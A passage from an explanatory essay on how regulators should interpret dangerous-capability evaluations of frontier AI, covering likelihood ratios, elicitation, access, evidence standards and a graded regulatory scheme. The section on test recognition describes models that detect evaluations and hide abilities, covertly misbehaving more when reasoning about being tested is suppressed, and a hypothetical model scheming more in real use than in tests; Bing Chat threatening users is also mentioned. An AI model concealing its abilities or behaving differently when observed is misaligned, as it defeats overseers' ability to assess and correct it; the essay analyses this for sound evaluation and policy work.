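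The gap between the two rates matters more than a high success rate. If the team broke 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, one failure would have a ratio of only 0.67. Five such failures would be slightly weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. Kaur therefore criticises evaluators who report only how often their attacks succeed.

Trials are easy to overcount. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run one trial, not 100. A second trial needs a different person or a fresh random start, and it can't use anything learned in the first.

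### Did the evaluators try hard enough?

Even thousands of trials can miss an ability if evaluators are bad at elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the flaws in one category of a cybersecurity test. When other researchers gave the same model better software to work with, it exploited 71% of those flaws on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

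That example is old, but the problem hasn't gone away with newer models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports what happened when evaluators let models work for longer, measured in tokens:

- Models solved around 8% of the tasks in AISI's set of short cyber challenges only when they had at least 10 million tokens.
- No model finished the cyber range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.
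- When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks, measured at 80% success, rose from roughly two hours to 14.

If a model's score is still rising when its token budget runs out, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, so its failure on the Cooling Tower range was weak evidence of inability.

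Finding the limit of what a model can do can take a lot of tokens. On its cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. But on HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which would be large enough to show that a model has stopped improving.

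A flat curve isn't conclusive either. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the test's rules can cause the plateau, for instance by not letting the model try again or check its work. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation methods is only a claim about one testing set-up.

Positive controls, which are models known to have the ability, let evaluators estimate how often a test misses it. Suppose a test flags 10% of models without the ability. If it catches 18 of 20 controls, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 0.11 and lowers a 5% probability of danger to 0.6%. If it catches only four of the 20, the ratio is 0.89 and the probability falls only to 4.5%. The report on the tested model would look the same in both cases. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as controls, but almost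 none publish the share of controls their tests catch.

### How testers can notice danger too late

A clean result also goes out of date as developers release stronger models. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of testers who track a steadily growing danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and want to know when it passes 5. Their tests never raise false alarms but sometimes miss what an AI model can do. Their estimate of the danger is the highest level detected so far.

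The chance of missing the crossing altogether depends on how well the tests cover the levels above 5:

chance of missing it = e^−(detection rate × range of danger covered).

With a detection rate of 0.5 at every level, the chance that the testers never notice the crossing is e^−(0.5 × 5), or about 8%. If they have few tests for the most dangerous abilities, so that the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, the exponent becomes −(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4) = −0.9, and the chance rises to about 41%. When the testers do notice, they are on average 1.27 steps late, where danger rises by one level per step. If they set the threshold above the range their good tests cover, they miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

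These numbers are only illustrations, and real dangers don't line up on a single scale, but the mistake is plausible. An evaluator who has many tests for moderately dangerous abilities and few for extreme ones may keep getting clean results on the hard tests because there are few of them. But if testers put all their effort into the hardest tests, they can't see how quickly models are approaching the threshold.

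### What if the model recognises the test?

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mix of records from tests and real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would correctly rate the test record as more likely to be a test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each company's family of closed models, the newest did best.

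This experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they act on that recognition unprompted. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite separate evidence that recognition can change behaviour. In experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, a model misbehaved covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test.

A pass can be much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models hide their ability. Suppose some of them recognise the earlier imaginary test, which has 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity and a 5% base rate, and hide their ability. The chance that a dangerous model passes is then 0.10 plus 0.90 times the share that do this.

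| Share of dangerous models that hide | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.6% | 9 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 1.6% | 7.2 |
| 50% | 0.61 | 3.1% | 4.5 |
| All | 1.11 | 5.5% | 0 |

If half of the dangerous models hide, a flag is still useful, but a pass loses most of its value. In the earlier example with invented figures, a pass needed a likelihood ratio below 0.19 to justify lifting the reporting requirement and below 0.63 to justify lifting the safeguards. If 20% of dangerous models hide, a pass still justifies lifting the safeguards but not the reporting requirement. If they all hide, a pass makes danger slightly more probable, because every dangerous model passes while some safe ones are flagged.

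Repeating the test doesn't help much. If a fifth of dangerous models hide their ability in every test, no number of passes can bring the ratio below 0.2. Positive controls can also mislead, since a control that doesn't hide its ability is easier to detect than a model that does.

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort safety claims by how well they hold up against this problem. A claim that a model can do something still holds if the model did it in a test, but a claim that it does so less than 10% of the time may not hold. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs but 25% of the time in real use, so it meets a 10% limit only in the test.

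*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues more generally that a model that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability being tested. On this theory, changing the evaluator can solve the problem, but pushing the tested model harder doesn't. A safety argument that relies only on the model's behaviour therefore holds only if the model cooperates.

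### What does better access add?

Outside evaluators often see little of the model they are testing. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators can only send prompts and read the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. White-box access lets evaluators inspect the whole model and train it further.

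Each level of access can remove some reasons for a false negative. Even when evaluators have only black-box access, the developer can give them a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, so they can tell whether the original model is unable to do a task or is only refusing. With white-box access, they can train the model on the dangerous task and see whether a hidden ability appears. This can work against deliberate underperformance too, but it requires examples of the task done well, as Barnett and Thiergart note, and nobody has examples of a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

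Evaluators also need enough time. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which leaves little time to fix a broken tool and start again. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access and time, but Charnock and colleagues complain that it doesn't specify what this means in practice.

Evaluators with deep access could leak trade secrets or information that helps attackers, so developers have reason to be careful. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards from other industries can probably manage these risks. For example, evaluators could examine the model through a controlled interface without receiving a copy.

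### Can tests set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited all of a model's abilities, and someone may later find a better method or train the model further. A model that fails a whole task might still have most of the skills it needs and pick up the rest from instructions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests generally couldn't rule out a given harmful ability.

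However, a regulator worried about misuse only needs an upper limit on what attackers could get out of the model, not on what anyone could ever get out of it. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle establish this limit if they were better than the attackers at eliciting the model's abilities and finding ways to cause harm. They doubt that evaluators currently are, especially when the attackers are governments. But an evaluation team has a real advantage over a criminal with a modest budget if it has a version of the model that doesn't refuse, can train the model, and can use a hundred times as many tokens.

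A clean result is also stronger evidence of safety when the model fails by a wide margin. *Safety Cases* (2024) rates the argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe as potentially strong, if developers can show that the model falls well short of the danger. The forum post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* similarly argues that a model that fails an easy test is probably safe, but that passing one doesn't show whether a model is dangerous. If a model can't take over a single machine in an undefended network, even after skilled evaluators have trained it for the task, it is unlikely to break into a well-defended company next month.

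Barnett and Thiergart are right that tests can't establish a permanent upper limit on a model's abilities for all users, but they can establish a usable one for particular attackers with particular resources over a set period. Such limits are easiest to establish for weak models, where they are least needed. *Safety Cases* rates this kind of argument as weak for more advanced systems, because those systems would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. The best models already solve AISI's hardest cyber range, so nobody can argue that they are far below the danger level for hacking.

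The argument that relies on evaluators outdoing attackers also fails if the worry is a model acting on its own, since the model might use abilities that no evaluator elicited. The argument is also much harder to defend once people can download the model. A developer that hosts its own model can watch for new elicitation methods and tighten its safeguards, but a limit for a downloadable model has to hold against whatever tools and training anyone applies to it later. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore asks developers to do elicitation testing before they release such a model, while they can still decide to withhold it.

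## What evidence should regulators require?

A regulator can reasonably require a developer to file reports before anyone has shown that a test predicts harm. Before banning a model because of a test result, the regulator should know how often the test is wrong, have a second team confirm the result, and have evidence from outside the test that the ability it measures leads to serious harm. Researchers have proposed many standards for running and reporting evaluations, but these mostly don't specify how accurate a test must be to justify each legal duty.

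Strict triggers are also hard to check, because they hide what the flagged models would have done.

### Should regulators wait for better evidence?

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for any far-reaching AI policy. The best argument for this view is that a rule based on a wrong theory of harm is sure to impose burdens and may prevent nothing. The group also wanted research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do without it. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the effect was much smaller than people would have expected from written test scores, which shows why this research matters.

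*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring a high standard of evidence before regulating can stop governments from collecting the evidence they would need to meet it. Companies control much of that information. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong after Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation until long after it was needed.

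A clean record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth. At 95% confidence, nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about the procedures developers must follow. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but that it is also a reason to require developers to register models, report risk assessments and disclose incidents.

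Critics can answer that paperwork is a burden too, and that reporting duties tend to grow into stricter ones. Casper and colleagues point out that the leading developers have already promised to do the most burdensome things on their list. They add that if the reports later lead lawmakers to go further, it will be because of what the reports contained. This reply is convincing for registration and incident reports, but less so for a compulsory outside assessment before release, which could delay a product for weeks if qualified assessors are scarce.

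The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Many supporters of evidence-based policy also want more testing before release, more disclosure, and legal protection for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues accept that a ban requires carefully weighing costs and benefits.

Some people support triggers but think it is too early to put specific ones into law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, ran an opinion piece making this case during the debate over SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The piece favoured "if-then commitments", which are promises to adopt certain safeguards if a model shows a certain ability. People who disagree about whether the ability will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. But the piece argued that nobody yet knew enough about which abilities to look for, how to test for them or which safeguards would work,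 so the law should make companies write commitments and keep them, while the government offered guidance on the contents.

But developers would then choose the thresholds, and they have reason to set them too high. The argument is also weaker now for cybersecurity than for biology. Evaluators in cybersecurity have difficult, realistic tests, and models have broken into real systems, while in biology, predicting harm from test scores is still mostly guesswork. A legislature could allow for this difference by writing the procedure into law and letting an agency set and revise each trigger, so that correcting a bad trigger wouldn't require a new law.

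Newsom said in his veto that regulation should rest on empirical evidence. In November 2026 he released recommendations for mandatory independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and for giving the state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)). His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

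### What have researchers proposed?

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish the assumptions behind each evaluation and justify them to outside experts. A developer that relied on the simulated network test would have to explain why it believes that it has thought of every way the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test couldn't break into a real company, and that its staff have drawn out everything the model can do. If the experts found the justification inadequate, development would stop.

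Asking the developer first makes sense because it knows the most about the model. But Barnett and Thiergart think many of these assumptions can't currently be well justified, especially for models that act on their own. Taken literally, their rule would halt frontier development now, even at companies whose models are safe, which is worthwhile only if the loss ratio is very high. A regulator who assumes a lower ratio could still require the declarations and let the strength of the justification decide which duty applies.

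Other proposals concern how evaluators run the test. In *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) proposed that a group of independent researchers within the AI Act's institutions write EU standards and keep revising them. They wanted evaluations to have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability, which means that other institutions can run the same test on their own equipment without rebuilding it. The EU's Code of Practice now includes the first three but unfortunately omits portability, and a regulator can't easily check a result that only the developer can produce.

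RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices for each stage of an evaluation, from design to documentation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU, has since published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. This guide recommends recording whether a benchmark measures the ability itself, measures something related, or predicts a later outcome. It also recommends comparing any marks given by software with human judgements on a representative sample. It doesn't cover how to interpret the results, which is the guidance regulators most need.

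For reporting, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks, which they developed with 23 experts. Some of its questions would help anyone who later wanted to validate a test:

- Which results would show that the model has the dangerous ability, and which would rule it out?
- What would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, and did the developer write that down beforehand?
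- How does the developer expect models to score in the near future?

Under the reporting standard set by McCaslin and colleagues, a developer can keep hazardous details out of the public report if an independent body sees them and confirms in a statement that it has. But the standard covers only the reporting of evaluations, so a developer could complete the checklist for a poor test.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) extracted 730 recommendations from 52 studies of AI evaluation, more than any agency could enforce. Guidance on how accurate an evaluation must be is harder to find. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends setting the standard of evidence before testing where possible. It also argues, correctly, that no single accuracy threshold could establish validity for every use, so the regulator has to choose one for each decision.

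Experts seem to want stronger evidence for harsher consequences. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) had 166 experts rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Support for capability thresholds fell as the consequences became harsher. It averaged 1.21 for deciding when a model needs more safeguards, 0.79 for deciding whether to deploy it, and 0.50 for deciding whether to pause development. The average was exactly zero for whether crossing a risk threshold should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment. The answers date from autumn 2024, and Schuett and colleagues warn that a survey about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

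### A graded scheme

The scheme below combines these proposals with practice in hiring, lending, medicine and forensics. No government has adopted it. Its likelihood ratios are based on the invented costs used earlier and a base rate of 5%, so a regulator would have to substitute its own figures.

For delays and bans, the scheme uses a cautious version of the likelihood ratio:

cautious ratio of a flag = lowest plausible sensitivity / highest plausible false-positive rate,

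where each figure is a one-sided 95% bound. Suppose evaluators try a test on 30 models that have the ability and 30 that lack it, and get 27 of each right. The observed ratio is 9. But the sensitivity could be as low as 76% and the false-positive rate as high as 24%, so the cautious ratio is only 3.2. With 100 models of each kind and 90 of each right, the observed ratio is still 9, and the cautious one rises to 5.1.

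| Minimum evidence | Reporting and inspection | Required safeguards | Temporary delay | Prohibition | Source of the demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | A named harm and a plausible route to it | An ability that someone would need to cause the harm | That ability, shown in conditions close to real use | The same, plus outside evidence that the ability leads to serious harm | Hiring (job analysis) and drug approval (graded surrogates) |
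| Error rates | Publish any that exist | Published with 95% bounds | Cautious ratio above 4.8 | Cautious ratio above 21, counting other independent evidence | Forensics and medical screening |
| Independent replication | None | A second team checks the logs and scoring | A second team repeats the test | A second team uses a different test | Forensics (second examiner) |
| Positive controls | None | 30, plus 30 models without the ability | 100 of each kind with 90% right, or 16 of each with no errors | 65 of each kind with no errors, unless other evidence contributes | Forensics (black-box studies) |
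| Revalidation date | Every year | Every new generation of models | Delay lapses after three months unless renewed | Every six months | Credit scoring and accelerated drug approval |
| Right of appeal | Written objection | Written objection, with a decision in 30 days | Hearing within two weeks | Hearing before the ban, then review by a court | Accelerated drug approval |

Regulators need the least evidence to require reporting and inspection, because the main purpose of both is to produce evidence. Passing a test shouldn't exempt a developer from them, since the regulator also has to learn what happens with the models that pass.

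**Safeguards** are compulsory by default for every frontier model under the invented costs, and a developer can drop them only if the model passes a test whose pass result has a likelihood ratio below 0.63. A test that classified 27 out of 30 models of each kind correctly meets this requirement comfortably, because a cautious estimate of that ratio is 0.31. Evaluators should worry most about misses here, and should check for models that hide their ability.

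**A delay** lapses by default. If the regulator can't strengthen its case in three months, the developer can release the model with safeguards.

Prohibition is hard to justify with a test alone. A laboratory would need 65 models with the ability and 65 without it, all reasonably different, and the evaluators would have to classify every one correctly. Other evidence can make up the difference. If a test has a cautious ratio of 5.1, and the model's record in monitored use provides independent evidence with a ratio of 5, their combined ratio is about 25.

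If a model is already attacking real systems, the regulator can stop it at once and hold the hearing within days.

One objection is that using the cautious ratio favours developers too much. The rule for minimising expected cost uses the best estimate of the ratio, and when the possible harm is grave, a shortage of control models is a poor reason to allow a dangerous product. Using the cautious ratio is a policy choice to put the burden of proof on the government before it delays or bans a product. A legislature more worried about missing dangerous products could use the best estimate for delays and keep the cautious ratio for bans.

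Requirements may also have to vary with the type of risk. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews research on whether people could lose control of AI systems and finds weak external validity in every study. It still argues that weak evidence does not justify inaction, because the harm could be irreversible, and it advises against uniform standards for very different risks. The scheme can allow for this through the loss ratio, which is higher for irreversible harms. The regulator should still have to name the harm and the ability, because otherwise it could restrict anything.

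### One flagged model

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in a month. In a single evaluation, the model takes over 33 of the 40 machines in the simulated network, and the trigger is 30. The evaluators have checked the test on 30 models of each kind and classified 27 of each correctly. The developer objects that nobody was defending the network, and that criminals can already download a model nearly as good.

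The reporting duty already applies. Before imposing anything beyond it, the regulator needs to know the probability that the model could break into real companies (32% on the best estimate, 14% on the cautious one) and how much harm a restriction would prevent. The developer's objection is partly about the amount of harm prevented. The table shows how the thresholds change if the developer is partly right.

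| Net harm prevented, compared with the original assumption | Safeguards justified if the probability exceeds | Delay justified if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3.2% | 20% |
| Half | 6.3% | 33% |
| A quarter | 12% | 50% |

Safeguards are justified in every row, even on the cautious estimate. A delay is justified only if the regulator uses the best estimate and completely rejects the developer's objection. When the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* suggests asking whether the same action is justified under each, as requiring safeguards is here.

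The regulator should also send the model to a second team, with a different network and staff watching for intruders. If the second test is as accurate as the first, makes errors independent of the first test's and also flags the model, the cautious probability rises to 35%. A delay is then justified unless the harm at stake is only a quarter of what was assumed. If the model passes the second test, the probability falls back to the base rate of 5%, and safeguards are worthwhile only if the original assumption about harm was roughly right. Neither result justifies a ban. If the second result won't be ready in time, the developer could start by releasing the model to a few vetted customers.

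On appeal, the developer could support its claim about the downloadable model by having the evaluators run both tests on that model, with the same tools and token budget. If it did as well as the new model, restricting the new model would prevent little harm. If it did much worse, the objection would fail. The dispute would then be about a measurement, which is easier to settle at a hearing than a general argument about how dangerous hacking tools are.

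### How a trigger removes its own validation data

In the 200-model example, the test flagged 28 models, nine of them dangerous, and passed 172, one of them dangerous. Suppose the regulator blocks the 28 flagged models and every dangerous model that reaches the public causes visible harm. The regulator then sees one harmful model among the other 172.

Now suppose the test is useless and all 28 flagged models are safe. The regulator again sees one harmful model among 172, so its records look the same whether the test catches 90% of dangerous models or none. Supporters of the rule can claim it prevented nine disasters and critics that it blocked 28 harmless products, and the regulator can't tell from its data who is right. Lenders also don't know whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid, but they can approve a few to find out.

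Models that score just below the trigger stay in use, so regulators can examine their record. If models that took over 28 or 29 machines have already helped with serious attacks, the trigger of 30 is probably too high. The absence of such attacks would be only weak evidence about a model that took over 38.

Uplift trials are the most direct remedy, because a blocked model can still be tested if the developer gives access only to the trial's participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is one source of advice on running them. Because a trial has to stop well before anyone is harmed, it can show that a model makes more people capable of an attack, but not that any of them would carry one out.

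**Staged access** supplies evidence about real settings. A regulator could let security firms use a flagged model against clients who have agreed to it and whose staff are on duty. If the model got into 12 of 40 such companies, the regulator would learn much more about external validity than it could from any simulated network. After releasing the model with safeguards, the developer could also take a sample of the hacking requests its filters blocked, rerun them on an unfiltered copy in an isolated network, and see how many would have worked. This would recover some of the evidence that the safeguards hide. Rerunning requests would need strict privacy rules, and it would be too dangerous for biology.

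**Incident data** record actual harm. Newsom's recommendations and Casper and colleagues' list both include wider incident reporting. To be useful for validation, a report has to name the model and version, and someone must have recorded the model's test scores before the incident. Researchers also need to know how many people used the model, since ten incidents among 10,000 users is a much higher rate than ten among ten million. Many reports will not name the model because attackers hide the tools they use.

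In a retrospective test, evaluators run a new test on older models that nobody restricted and compare the scores with what people did with those models. The test didn't exist when the models were trained, so they can't have trained on it, which removes one common source of error. Suppose evaluators test 40 older models, four of which were used in serious attacks, and the test flags three of those four. The estimated sensitivity is 75%, but with so few cases it could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. Defences and hacking software have also changed, so an older model's record may not apply to a new model with the same score.

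For this to work, developers would have to keep retired models available for testing, which a law could require. A regulator that blocks a closed model could also write down what harm it expects from that level of ability, then check the forecast once an equally capable open-weight model is in use.

Even together, these methods provide little evidence about the rarest catastrophes. But they could show that a test is useless, and a regulator that learned this from a staged release could drop the trigger before it blocked many safe models.

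### Who should run the validation, and who should pay?

Developers have the money, the models and the most expertise, but they gain from a reassuring result. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, the statement that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set had the second-highest average score of the 98 statements (1.54). The experts preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or the companies (0.79) for checking whether a model has crossed a threshold.

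Outside evaluators also have a conflict of interest if the developer hires them. Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) quotes California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who says evaluators tell her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in". The state passed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators. Accreditation wouldn't remove this conflict, because an accredited firm also wants its contract renewed.

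It would be better for developers to pay into a common fund and for the regulator to choose the evaluators, so that a developer couldn't drop a firm for giving it bad news. Hong's laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so two trials a year on that scale would cost six developers about $630,000 each. That is about 0.13% of revenue for a company with $500 million a year, the level at which California's fuller duties begin.

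The people who validate a test should also be separate from those who run or sell it. In a blind test, one laboratory could build the control models, another could run the evaluation, and the regulator could publish the error rates. Government laboratories are well placed to build the controls, since few others should be training models to break into networks. But a government that wants its companies to lead the world may be reluctant to find reasons to delay them, so outsiders should be able to inspect its methods. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends publishing, with each evaluation, a record of who carried it out, what access they had, how they managed conflicts of interest, and which materials others can examine.

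A common fund could also pay for tests that nobody runs now. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes, and most followed none.

The law may limit how much testing a regulator can demand. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (2026) points out that regulators have little guidance on when requiring an evaluation is proportionate. They can use the loss ratio to get a rough answer. Suppose a regulator can only delay a model or release it, a needless delay costs $1 billion, and each dangerous model released without a delay causes $4 billion in avoidable harm. Across the 200 models, releasing everything costs $40 billion and following the imaginary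 test costs $23 billion. The test saves $17 billion, or $85 million per model, so under these assumptions a regulator could justify requiring any equally accurate evaluation that costs less than $85 million per model.
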